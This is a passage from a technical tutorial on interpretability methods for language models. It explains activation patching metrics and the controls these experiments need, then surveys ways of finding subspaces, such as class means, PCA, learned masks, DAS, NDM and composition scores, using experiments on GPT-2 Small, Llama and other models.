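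Interchange accuracy avoids these problems but does not count partial effects, so it works poorly when several heads share a signal. It can also overstate the importance of whichever head happens to push the answer over the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such yes-or-no measures more suitable for confirming a hypothesis than for searching. Interchange accuracy also needs to be compared with how often the unpatched model gives the predicted answer. If the unpatched model already outputs "apple" by mistake on 8% of the base prompts, an interchange accuracy of 8% is no evidence of an effect.

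Raw probabilities are a common alternative, but the same change in logits can have very different effects on them. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities can also hide heads that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda looked for such heads in GPT-2 Small by patching activations from normal IOI prompts into prompts where the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03. No head could lower that average by more than 0.03, and a head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected. One head that Wang and colleagues had identified as harmful lowered it by 0.022, so it went undetected, although it was detected when the effect was measured by logit difference.

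### Comparisons to run each time

An FLDD of 18% could be an excellent result if patching the head's whole activation gives 20%, so the researcher should also run the whole-site patch on the same prompt pairs. The subspace patch can have the larger effect, but if it does a lot while the whole-site patch does almost nothing, the subspace result needs an explanation. One harmless explanation applies to the order-swapped IOI pair. Late in the model, the residual stream at the last token already contains the source run's answer, "Mary", so copying the whole stream there reproduces "Mary" and looks like no effect.

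Patching random subspaces of the same dimension shows how much an arbitrary subspace of that size would change the answer. On its own, this test is easy to pass, because the chosen direction may move the activation much further than a random one. A random direction in a 64-dimensional activation captures on average only 1/64 of the squared length of the difference between the runs, so patching it typically moves the activation about an eighth as far as patching the whole site. A stricter comparison scales the random change to the same length as the real one. Wessel did this for the steering vectors that raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on ABA patterns to 86%. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.5%, so the size of the change couldn't account for the improvement.

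Changing the source prompt tests whether the patch carries the intended signal. With a source unrelated to boxes, the model should not switch to "apple". With a source that has the same order signal as the base prompt but different objects, a pure order patch should leave the answer at "jar". With a source that shares only the signal under study, the effect should remain. Wessel tested this last case with patterns that followed the same rule but had no tokens in common. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the rule heads into prompts with one example gave 83% accuracy on ABA whether or not the tokens matched. In Gemma 2-2B, sources with no shared tokens produced only 69% of the effect seen with matching tokens, so the rule heads there probably also carry some information about the specific tokens.

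The researcher should also test on objects and sentence templates that were not used to find the subspace. A subspace fitted only to "apple" and "jar" might separate those two words without carrying a general order signal. Makelov and colleagues split their 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places equally between training and testing, and used two of their three templates for training and the third for testing. When they trained on only two names in one template, the FLDD was significantly higher on the training prompts than on a test set with all the names and templates. For the box task, it would make sense to hold out some list positions too, since a subspace that separates first from second may not work for seventh.

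Finally, the researcher should swap the base and source prompts and patch again. In the original box pair, the order hypothesis predicts "apple", the first object in the base prompt. A damaged model that falls back on the first object would also answer "apple". With the prompts swapped, the base answer is "pen", and the order hypothesis predicts "cup", the second object. A fallback to the first object would then give "pen", so it can't be mistaken for an order signal.

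The direction of copying also matters when one prompt lacks information that the model needs. Suppose two heads carry a signal and the model answers correctly if it gets the signal from either one. Copying one head from the working run into the failing run restores the answer. Copying one head from the failing run into the working run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the signal. If the model needs both heads, copying one into the failing run doesn't restore the answer, but copying one into the working run breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda call copying into the failing run denoising and copying into the working run noising. Denoising tests whether the patched part is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary.

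### Keeping only correct answers

Researchers often discard prompts that the model gets wrong before patching. If the model fails to track the pen to Box B in the source run, there may be no correct signal to copy. FLDD is also misleading when the model favours the wrong answer in the base run. If a patch moves the logit difference from −1 to −2, it has pushed the model further towards the predicted answer, but the FLDD is −100%.

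Keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly narrows the claim that a successful patch can support. The patch shows how the model uses a signal on those prompts, but gives little information about why the model fails on others. The filter can also remove much of the data. GPT-2 XL had an average accuracy of 49% on the 145 pairs of factual prompts that Zhang and Nanda collected, so requiring a correct answer to both prompts would discard at least half of the pairs.

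The prompts that remain after filtering may also be unrepresentative. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, in prompts with 20 groups of objects, the order signal dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. If a model made most of its mistakes in the middle of the list, filtering would leave mostly prompts about the ends and make order seem more important than it is. The researcher should report how many prompts the filter removed and from which list positions, along with interchange accuracy on the unfiltered set.

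Filtering after the patch is much harder to justify. Suppose that out of 100 patches, 20 give the predicted answer, 5 give the original answer and 75 give something else. Interchange accuracy is 20%, but discarding the 75 would raise it to 80% and hide that the patch usually broke the model.

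## Finding the subspace from activations

The patching formula needs a matrix V whose columns span the subspace, which the examples so far have taken as given. Researchers usually compute V from cached activations, which are vectors stored while the model runs on many prompts. Some methods use only these activations, while others also need labels, a predicted answer for each patch, or a later head known to use the signal.

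### Differences between class means

Suppose a researcher has cached the z of one S-inhibition head at the last token of 1,000 IOI prompts. In half of them the repeated name came first in the opening clause, and in the other half it came second. The simplest candidate for the place direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

v ∝ mean(z | first) − mean(z | second)

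Averaging cancels anything that varies independently of place, such as which names appear. The method requires no training and runs the model once per prompt.

For a signal with K values, the researcher subtracts the overall mean activation from the mean activation for each value to get K offsets. The offsets add up to zero when weighted by how common each value is. They therefore span at most K − 1 dimensions, or six for a signal with seven list positions.

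The offsets also allow an edit without a source run. To change the name from John to Mary, the researcher subtracts the offset for John and adds the one for Mary:

z_edited = z − u_John + u_Mary

If u_John is (2, 0) and u_Mary is (−1, 1), the edit changes an activation of (2.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5). It adds the same (−3, 1) to every John activation, so it is closer to steering than to patching. In a later paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda made supervised edits to the names and positions represented in IOI head activations.

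Unbalanced prompts are the usual problem. Suppose the repeated name is always Mary or John, and it is Mary in 60% of the first-place prompts but only 40% of the second-place prompts. The difference in means then includes a fifth of the difference between the Mary and John offsets, so a patch along v also changes the name a little. Balancing the prompts fixes this, but the difference in means still includes any component that varies with the label, even if later layers ignore it.

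### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. The researcher makes the cached activations the rows of a matrix Z, subtracts the average row from each, and computes the singular value decomposition (SVD), Z = USVᵀ. The columns of this V are orthonormal directions, sorted from most to least by how much the activations vary along them. The first k columns span the candidate subspace. If s_i is the i-th diagonal entry of S, direction i accounts for a share s_i²/(s_1² + s_2² + …) of the variance. For a 64-dimensional head activation, the decomposition takes very little compute compared with running the model.

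A direction with large variance can have little effect on the answer. Suppose a head's activations have a variance of 9 along a direction that later layers don't use, and a variance of 1 along the direction that carries the place signal. The first component then explains 90% of the variance, but patching it doesn't change the answer. Running the SVD on the differences z_source − z_base from prompt pairs that differ only in the signal helps, because it removes directions along which the two runs' activations are the same.

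Queries and keys suit PCA better, because a head uses them only through their dot products. When a head divides its attention among four answer options, only the differences between the four keys matter, because softmax ignores any amount added equally to all scores. These differences span at most three dimensions, and the part of the query at right angles to them can't affect this division. If the keys for A, B, C and D are similar from one question to the next, a single three-dimensional subspace should work for all questions.

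In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues looked for low-rank subspaces of this kind in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They studied "correct letter" heads, which help the model give the label of the right option in multiple-choice questions. Their explanation of these heads was only partial when they tested it on a wider range of prompts, including some with randomised labels. A principal component depends on the prompts used to compute it, so a subspace found from questions labelled A to D may not carry over to other labels.

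### Learning a mask over directions

PCA produces a list of directions, and a learned mask selects the ones that matter for the answer. Give each direction v_i a mask value m_i, which is 1 if the patch includes the direction and 0 if it doesn't:

z_patched = z_base + Σ m_i (v_i · (z_source − z_base)) v_i

The researcher wants the patch to produce the predicted answer with as few directions as possible. A natural objective is to minimise

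average of −log p(predicted answer after the patch) + λ × (number of directions with m_i = 1)

The first term falls as the predicted answer becomes more probable. The second term adds λ for each direction, so including another direction lowers the total only if it lowers the first term by more than λ.

Gradient descent can't minimise a count, because a count changes in jumps. So during training the researcher lets each m_i take any value between 0 and 1, and replaces the count with a smooth penalty such as λ Σ √m_i. This penalty is 2λ for four directions at 0.25, but only λ for one direction at 1. A plain sum would give λ in both cases. The square root therefore pushes training towards a few fully patched directions rather than many partly patched ones. After training, the researcher rounds each m_i to 0 or 1 and tests the rounded mask on new prompts.

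Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, introduced this kind of objective for whole heads and MLPs, and the derivation above applies it to directions instead. They trained a mask over the 1,640 heads and MLPs of LLaMA-13B, patching only what each one adds at the last token. The prompts assigned values to variables such as x and asked for a sum or difference. They wanted to find the components that fetch the value of x before the model does the arithmetic.

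They stated two requirements, which they called desiderata. If the source prompt has a different value of x, the patched model should give the source answer. If the source prompt has a different operation, the patched model should keep the base answer, because fetching x doesn't depend on what happens to it next. The loss adds up the two requirements. On held-out prompts, scored by the first digit of the answer, the results were as follows:

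| Mask trained on | Different value: gives source answer | Different operation: keeps base answer |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 18% | 91% |
| Value requirement only | 93% | 11% |
| Both requirements | 84% | 82% |

Each trained mask had ten components. The mask trained on values alone contained only MLPs, nearly all in late layers. Davies and colleagues suggest that these MLPs write the finished answer. If so, patching them would copy the source answer regardless of why it differed. The mask trained on both requirements contained nine heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP. It also worked on multiplication, which was not in the training data, with scores of 84% and 91%.

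A mask over directions can fail in the same way if the researcher sets only one requirement. For the order signal in the box task, the first requirement could be that the answer becomes "apple", and the second could be the earlier control, in which a source with the same order leaves the answer at "jar". Tang and colleagues also used learned masks in their work on the box task.

The value of λ determines the size of the mask. Davies and colleagues tried several values and found that the mask needed at least about ten components to score well on both requirements. With fewer, changing the value of x often failed to change the answer, probably because the mask left out some of the heads that fetch it.

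### Sparse interventions across many heads

A search within one head can miss a signal that many heads share. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, searched the z vectors of all heads in all layers at once, at the last token. They looked for a small set of individual coordinates, which they call neurons, that would make a model perform a task without being shown examples. Their method works as follows:

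1. For each coordinate, compute its average on prompts with ten worked examples and subtract its average on prompts with none.
2. Multiply this difference by the gradient of the correct answer's logit with respect to the coordinate. The product estimates how much adding the difference would raise the logit.
3. Select the n coordinates with the largest estimates.
4. Repeatedly adjust the selection and the amount added to each coordinate to make the correct answer more probable, without exceeding n coordinates.

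The limit n serves the same purpose as λ in a learned mask. But the method is steering rather than patching, because it adds a fixed amount to each coordinate.

Ernst and colleagues tested 12 tasks, such as translating English words into French, on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Between 1 and 64 coordinates, fewer than 0.1% of those available, were typically enough to make a model perform the task. The model was often as accurate as it was with ten examples in its prompt. Small selections of coordinates clearly did better when spread over several layers than when confined to one.

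The fourth step is needed because the estimates treat each coordinate separately and assume that its effect grows in proportion to the change. In the translation task, some of the 16 highest-ranked coordinates in Llama 3.2 3B lowered the correct logit when the researchers changed them one at a time. When they changed two coordinates in different layers together, the effects interacted.

The small number of coordinates is surprising because, as in the residual stream, nothing in the architecture makes the individual coordinates of z special. The result is good evidence that a small intervention spread over many heads can start a task, but weaker evidence that each selected coordinate has its own meaning.

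### Distributed alignment search

A mask can only choose from directions that the researcher supplies. DAS learns new directions by training a rotation matrix R:

1. Choose a number of dimensions, k, and start with any rotation.
2. For a pair of prompts, multiply both activations by R. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation, and rotate the result back.
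3. Run the rest of the model on the patched activation and compute a loss, such as −log p(predicted answer).
4. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust R while keeping it a rotation. Leave the model's own weights unchanged.
5. Repeat with other pairs until the loss stops falling, then test on pairs that played no part in training.

If D is a diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros, the swap is

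z_patched = z_base + RᵀDR(z_source − z_base)

This is the earlier patching formula, with the first k rows of R as the columns of V.

The loss depends only on the model's answer, so the training pairs determine which signal DAS looks for. To find the place direction in IOI, Makelov and colleagues trained on several hundred pairs. In half of them both prompts used the same two names, and in the other half all four names were different. The target was always the name that would be correct if the place signal came from the source prompt. When all four names are different, copying a name from the source run can't produce the target, because the source names aren't in the base prompt.

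DAS takes much more compute than class means or PCA, because every training step runs the model forwards and backwards, and researchers must repeat the training for each site. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), Trinley, Alabi and colleagues trained DAS on the residual stream at every second layer of models with up to 13 billion parameters. They considered this search infeasible for models with 32 billion parameters or more, so they located the layers in those models by patching the whole residual stream.

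They chose DAS partly because the MIB benchmark found it to be the strongest method for locating causal variables. Their prompts introduce a person with a pronoun, such as a technician referred to as "they", then mention a customer referred to as "she", and ask for the technician's pronoun. The model might recall the stated pronoun, repeat the most recent one, or fall back on a stereotype about the occupation. The researchers trained a separate rotation for each hypothesis and tested it on three datasets, each designed to isolate one hypothesis. Interchange accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B was as follows:

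| Rotation trained for | Recency isolated | Stated pronoun isolated | Stereotype isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated pronoun | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Stereotype | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Most recent pronoun | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The first two rotations score about the same everywhere, so DAS has not clearly separated the stated pronoun from the stereotype. Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two subspaces overlap in most of the models, while the recency subspace is distinct. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers compared only "he", "she" and "they", so random guessing would score about 0.33.

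DAS always returns a subspace, even for a wrong hypothesis, so tests like these are essential. A subspace can also produce the predicted answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. This problem is more serious because a test on new prompts can miss it.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

A k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has k(d − k) adjustable parameters. One direction in a 64-dimensional head has 63, while a 100-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 66,800. More parameters make it easier to overfit the training pairs.

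Makelov and colleagues trained a single direction and a 100-dimensional subspace for the place signal in the residual stream after layer 8. The larger subspace raised FLDD from 141% to 190% and interchange accuracy from 75% to 89%. The place signal itself may have far fewer than 100 dimensions, because the subspace can include many directions along which the two runs agree, and patching those directions changes nothing.

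Overfitting can also make the wrong layer look relevant. When Makelov and colleagues ran an experiment with only two names, FLDD was above zero in some layers outside the circuit. It stayed low, though they had expected a stronger effect because a search can exploit noise when there are so few distinct activations.

A simple way to choose k is to train subspaces with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the smallest one beyond which the effect on held-out prompts stops growing. For a signal with K values, the K − 1 limit from class means is a reasonable starting point.

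Boundless DAS learns k during training. It gives the i-th rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on a trainable boundary c. For a single subspace starting at the first coordinate, the weight is approximately

w_i = σ((c − i)/β)

where σ is the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The patch swaps each coordinate by its weight. Suppose c is 10. When β is 1, coordinate 9 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 11 a weight of 0.27, so the loss changes smoothly as c moves. Training gradually lowers β. At 0.1, the two weights are above 0.9999 and below 0.0001, and the patch is almost an ordinary swap of the first ten coordinates. One boundary is enough because the rotation can move any useful direction to the front.

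Learning the subspace's size saves a separate search over k, but the result is not necessarily the smallest size that works. A larger subspace can carry everything a smaller one does, so unless the loss penalizes the number of dimensions, training does little to shrink the subspace.

### A carry that Boundless DAS did not find

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in addition. Dalton tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning and again after all of its training, patching its 4,096-dimensional residual stream rather than any single head.

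Each pair consisted of two four-digit additions with different carries into the tens or hundreds column. For example, 2314 + 1423 = 3737 has no carry into the tens column, while 2348 + 1439 = 3787 has a carry of 1. Moving only the carry from the second problem to the first should change the answer from 3737 to 3747, which neither run gives without a patch. The pairs also matched the digit before the target column and left the outgoing carry unchanged, so only one digit of the answer should change.

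Dalton used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing between candidate subspaces, and 64 for the final test. The candidates came from layers 7, 15, 23 and 31, at two positions, one after the preceding column and one just before the target column. For both versions of the model, the best location was layer 7, just before the target column. Dalton compared three training runs with different random seeds at that location.

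| | After supervised fine-tuning | After all training |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions selected | 2,137 (52.2%) | 2,102 (51.3%) |
| Interchange accuracy on tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Interchange accuracy on held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

On 64 held-out pairs, the first version of the patch gave the predicted answer once and the second version gave it eight times. The first version also altered other digits in more than a third of cases, so it mostly caused damage and rarely changed the carry.

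Selecting about half of the dimensions barely narrows down where the information is, since a random subspace of that size would contain about half of the squared difference between the two activations. A boundary would also end near the middle if it started there and the loss didn't clearly push it in either direction. Overfitting to the 1,024 tuning pairs can't explain the low accuracy, because accuracy was low on those pairs too, even though a subspace of 2,137 dimensions has about 4.2 million adjustable parameters, far more than that many pairs can determine.

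The activations contain some information about the carry. Dalton trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a value from an activation. At the last token of the prompt, the probes identified the incoming carry correctly 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then moved activations along a probe's direction to the average for the opposite carry. This affected the answer no more than moving them the same distance in random directions.

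A larger patch also failed. Dalton copied the whole residual stream at layer 27 for the eight tokens before the target column. The patched model preferred the predicted digit in 42% of cases but never gave the complete predicted answer.

The carry might be spread over more tokens or layers than any of these patches covered, or the model might store it in a non-linear form. Training may also have failed to find a subspace that exists, or the model might add numbers without using a carry as the hypothesis assumes. Dalton notes that the results can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiment is strong evidence against a carry that is easy to isolate at the tested sites, but not against one elsewhere in the model.

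The whole-site patch is also a check that takes little compute to run before training DAS. If neither it nor any smaller patch at that site works, the next step should be to reconsider the site or the hypothesis rather than add dimensions to the subspace.

### Gradients of later attention scores

When a researcher already knows which later head uses the signal, its attention scores can supply the direction without any training. Let x be the residual stream at the last token, and let k_1 and k_2 be a name mover's keys at the first and second names. Ignoring layer normalisation and a constant factor, the difference between the head's scores for the two names is

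(k_1 − k_2) · W_Q x

The gradient with respect to x is

g = W_Qᵀ(k_1 − k_2)

Moving x along g changes this difference the most for a given distance in the residual stream. It shifts the head's attention towards the first name, while moving x the opposite way shifts attention towards the second.

Makelov and colleagues computed this gradient after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They averaged it over many prompts and the three name movers, then scaled the average to length one. Because the names vary between prompts, averaging should mostly remove the parts of the keys that depend on a particular name and leave the part that depends on place.

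Makelov and colleagues also describe a shortcut, which uses the pseudoinverse of W_Q (the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none) to find a direction v such that W_Q v points along k_1 − k_2. This direction can differ from the gradient. If W_Q doubles the second of two coordinates and leaves the first alone, and the key difference is (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 2), while the pseudoinverse gives (1, 0.5). Moving along the gradient changes the score most per unit of distance, while moving along the pseudoinverse direction changes the query only along the key difference. They found that the two approaches gave broadly similar results in GPT-2 Small.

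The method needs only one forward and one backward pass per prompt. It uses attention scores instead of attention weights because softmax flattens out when a head puts nearly all its weight on one position. At a weight of 0.99, a small change in the relative score changes the weight by only about 1% as much. Layer normalisation is nearly linear in practice, so the score is nearly linear in x and its gradient is approximately valid for larger changes too.

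The researcher can multiply g by an earlier head's W_Oᵀ to get a direction in that head's z. This gives the direct effect of z on the later head's score, but doesn't include any effect through the layers in between.

The gradient gives a direction that could change a later head's attention, but activations may hardly vary along that direction on ordinary prompts. The method also finds only what the chosen head uses in its queries. Finding a signal that the head uses in its keys or values, or one that a different head uses, requires a separate gradient.

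### Dividing the whole space without labels

All the methods so far, except PCA, start with a particular signal or behaviour. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* instead proposes neighbor distance minimisation (NDM), which divides the whole residual stream into subspaces without labels, prompt pairs or answers.

A variable usually takes one value at a time. The previous token, for example, can be "the" or "under" but not both. If a subspace holds only that variable, many activations will look almost the same within it, so each will have a close neighbour. A subspace that mixes parts of two independent variables has many more possible combinations of values, so the nearest neighbour is usually further away.

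NDM trains a rotation R, splits the rotated coordinates into blocks, and minimises the average distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block. This can also be interpreted as lowering the entropy of the blocks, a measure of how spread out the activations are. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropy of the blocks makes them less dependent on one another.

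A separate rule sets the number and size of the blocks. Training starts with small blocks of equal size. At intervals, the method estimates the mutual information between pairs of blocks, which measures how much knowing one block reveals about the other, and divides it by the pair's combined dimension. If the result is above a threshold, the method merges the two blocks and continues training. It stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

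The researchers tested the blocks on five signals in GPT-2 Small, including the position and name of the repeated subject in IOI. They patched each block separately and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was in one block. The coefficient is 0 when all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 when one block accounts for nearly all of the effect. They considered anything above 0.6 satisfactory. Averaged over the five signals and three ways of scaling the effects, NDM scored 0.71, the better of two PCA divisions scored 0.38, and a random rotation scored 0.21.

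The result for IOI is less clear. In the layer 8 residual stream, NDM's unscaled scores were 0.63 for place and 0.50 for name. Another unsupervised method, which groups features learned by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many rarely active features), scored 0.73 and 0.74. NDM did better on both signals when the researchers divided the effects by block size. They reported NDM's scores for its best settings, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

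NDM also found blocks with separate roles in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each prompt made a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked about the same fact. In the layer 11 residual stream, a 256-dimensional block affected the model's use of its own knowledge, while a 64-dimensional block affected its use of the statement in the prompt. The patches covered every token position, so they do not show where in the prompt each block matters.

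The smallest starting blocks had 32 dimensions, so NDM can't isolate a signal that occupies only one or two, as the IOI place signal may. It also assumes that different variables lie at right angles. Some of the smaller blocks had no clear interpretation, and a researcher still needs suitable prompt pairs to find out what any block does.

### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Method | What it needs | Common failure |
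|---|---|---|---|
| How do activations differ between known values of a signal? | Class means | Labelled, balanced prompts | Includes correlated components that the model ignores |
| Which directions account for most of the variation? | PCA or SVD | Cached activations | Large variation may have no effect on the answer |
| Which of a given set of directions or heads produce the predicted answer? | Learned mask | Prompt pairs, predicted answers and more than one requirement | Finds the finished answer instead of the intended signal |
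| Can a small change spread over many heads start a behaviour? | Sparse interventions | Prompts with and without the behaviour | Coordinates that look useful alone interact or have the opposite effect |
| Does any subspace of a chosen size change the answer as predicted? | DAS | Many prompt pairs and a choice of k | Uses a route that the model normally doesn't |
| Does such a subspace exist when its size is unknown? | Boundless DAS | Many prompt pairs and a strict held-out test | Selects a large subspace that doesn't transfer |
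| What would change where a known later head attends? | Gradient of attention scores | The later head and the positions it chooses between | Activations may barely vary along the direction |
| What might a site contain when there is no hypothesis? | Unsupervised partition | Many activations from varied text | Misses signals much smaller than the starting blocks |

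## Finding the subspace from a head's weights

A head's weight matrices limit which directions it can write along, and a later head's matrices limit which of those it can respond to. A researcher can therefore look for candidate subspaces in the weights before running any prompts.

### Splitting a head into rank-1 parts

If a_j is the attention weight on position j, the head output is

W_O z = Σ_j a_j W_O W_V x_j

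W_O and W_V are both fixed, so they act as a single matrix, W_O W_V, which researchers call the OV matrix. In GPT-2 Small it is 768 by 768, but its rank (the number of dimensions its outputs can fill) is at most 64, the size of z.

The previous methods applied SVD to a table of activations. Applied to the OV matrix instead, it gives

W_O W_V = Σ_i s_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each of the 64 terms is a matrix of rank 1. It takes the dot product of its input with v_i, multiplies the result by the singular value s_i, and outputs that multiple of u_i. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), u is (1, 0) and s is 2. An input of (3, 4) has a dot product of 5 with v, so the term outputs (10, 0). The outputs for all other inputs lie on the same line through the origin.

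The 64 output lines are at right angles to one another, and every head output is the sum of its projections onto them. Each line is a ready-made candidate for a subspace patch at the head output. The head can produce an output along any line whose singular value isn't zero.

### Scoring connections between heads

A singular value measures how strongly the head amplifies one part of its input. It gives no information about whether a later head responds to the result. For that, Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score:

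CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix. W₂ is the later head's OV matrix for value composition, its QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, for query composition, and the transpose of that QK matrix for key composition. Vectors are rows here, so they pass through W₁ first. The double bars are the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the earlier head writes along directions the later head is sensitive to.

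Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, computed this score for pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier work had linked. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than random pairs, but scoring one rank-1 part at a time revealed clear outliers.

The difference follows from the formula. For a single part, s_i and v_i cancel, which leaves ‖u_iW₂‖/‖W₂‖. The square of the whole head's score is the average of the parts' squared scores, weighted by s_i². Suppose 63 parts score 0.04, close to what a random direction would score in GPT-2 Small, and one part scores 0.20. If all the singular values are equal, the whole head scores 0.047, only slightly more than if every part scored 0.04. The score would be even closer to 0.04 if the strong part had a smaller singular value than the others.

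Merullo and colleagues write 8.6 for head 6 in layer 8, and 8.6.2 for part 2 of that head, counting from zero. Part 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average part of its head when paired with name mover head 9.9. The other S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9 and 8.10) each had one dominant part too. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, connected to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two parts, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. On long sequences of random tokens, activations along these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

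The method found no such outlier in the one case of key composition tested, between a previous-token head and an induction head. That connection may use many dimensions, or directions that don't line up with the singular vectors.

A connection can also have a high score when the task barely uses it. Part 8.3.0 had the highest score of any part paired with 9.9, but removing it had almost no effect on how 9.9 chose between the two names in IOI. Head 8.3 seems to do something else. In sentences such as "I see the pork. I am eating", its attention weight on the noun averaged about 35% when the noun suited the verb and about 5% when it didn't. Researchers can use the score to find patches that might be worth running, but they still need to run them.

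### Moving along one line

To test the S-inhibition lines, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention weight on the indirect object minus its weight on the first mention of the subject. A score of 1 means all of the attention is on the correct name, and −1 means it is all on the wrong one.

They removed one part of one head by setting that part's singular value to zero and rebuilding W_O and W_V. Removing the part with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, although doing this to head 7.3 had little effect. We should expect modest drops because three other heads still carry the signal.

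A harsher test kept one part of each S-inhibition head and removed the other 63. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when the part kept was the one with the highest composition score, and to 0.04 when it was the one with the largest singular value. Choosing the part with the largest singular value would therefore have missed almost all of the signal.

Next, they replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the output direction of part 8.10.1. They used 200 IOI prompts, half with the indirect object first and half with the subject first. Multiples of one sign made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and multiples of the other sign made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. Random heads and parts with other functions didn't have this effect.

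The inserted vector came from the weights and was the same for every prompt, so it couldn't contain "Mary" or "John". But inserting it is steering at a strength the researchers chose, and the intervention also removes everything else head 8.10 writes.

Merullo and colleagues also patched the inhibition subspaces between pairs of nearly identical IOI prompts, partly because an intervention on a subspace can work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. The FLDD was 97.5%, so on average the patch removed almost all of the preference for the original name. Interchange accuracy was only 35%, meaning the patch made the other name win in about a third of cases. They cite an FLDD of 111.5% and an interchange accuracy of 45.1% for the direction that Makelov and colleagues found with gradients. The comparison is rough because that direction is in the residual stream, but the one-dimensional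 subspaces taken from the weights did nearly as well.

### Choosing from a longer list

Distinguishing two names takes only two values, so Merullo and colleagues designed the Laundry List task to test whether the same heads can select from more items. Each prompt lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in the order of purchase, and the model must name the missing object. For example, given "Today, I need to buy a cup, a pear and a ball. First, I will buy the ball, then the cup, and then the", the model should answer "pear". The researchers drew the objects from a set of 22 and made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

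GPT-2 Small does badly at this as the list grows and tends to name the last object, whether or not it is correct. The S-inhibition heads attend to objects that have already appeared twice, much as they attend to the repeated name in IOI.

Moving along one head's line could shift head 9.9's attention to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between. The researchers therefore combined the lines from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, leaving out 7.3 because it had mattered least. They set each of the three coordinates to values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, for a total of 9,261 combinations. For each one, they recorded which position on the list 9.9 attended to most on average.

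The three-dimensional space divided into regions, one for each place in the list. The first and last objects had their own regions, and each added object took a new wedge between them. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to fragment.

In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues set the three coordinates to the region for the correct answer's place on the list. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight, which matches the unmodified model's accuracy with four. Choosing the region requires knowing the correct place, so this isn't a practical way to improve the model, but it is evidence that the later heads can use the space better than the S-inhibition heads do on their own. They conclude that the crowding of the regions contributes to the failures on long lists. Fragmentation and low accuracy appear together, but the intervention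 can't rule out other causes, especially since accuracy also fell as lists grew when the region was set correctly.

The three coordinates carry an order signal. The objects changed from prompt to prompt, but the same coordinate values kept sending 9.9's attention to the same place on the list. An identity signal for "pear" would have sent attention to the pear wherever it was listed, so there would have been no stable regions for first, second and third. 9.9 copies the word it attends to into the answer.

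This applies only to the selected lines. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads also carry a weaker signal about the name, which could lie along some of the other parts. The lists also had a regular format, so the regions might partly reflect token position rather than place on the list.

Merullo and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, where one S-inhibition head works mainly through one part. They also tested larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, on the Laundry List task. Accuracy fell more slowly in the larger models, but the team did not investigate whether the mechanism was the same.

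### Tracing the cause of one attention decision

A composition score describes what two heads could do on any prompt. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) combines the weights with the activations from one prompt to find out why a head attended where it did.

Take a head that attends from position d to position s. They look for the smallest subspace, and the smallest set of earlier heads and MLPs, such that the head wouldn't have attended to s if those components hadn't written to that subspace. The SVD of the QK matrix supplies the candidate directions. If W_QᵀW_K = Σ_k σ_k p_k r_kᵀ, the attention score is

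x_dᵀ W_QᵀW_K x_s = Σ_k (x_d · p_k) σ_k (r_k · x_s)

Each term pairs a direction on the query side with a direction on the key side. A term is large only if each position has a large component along the direction for its side.

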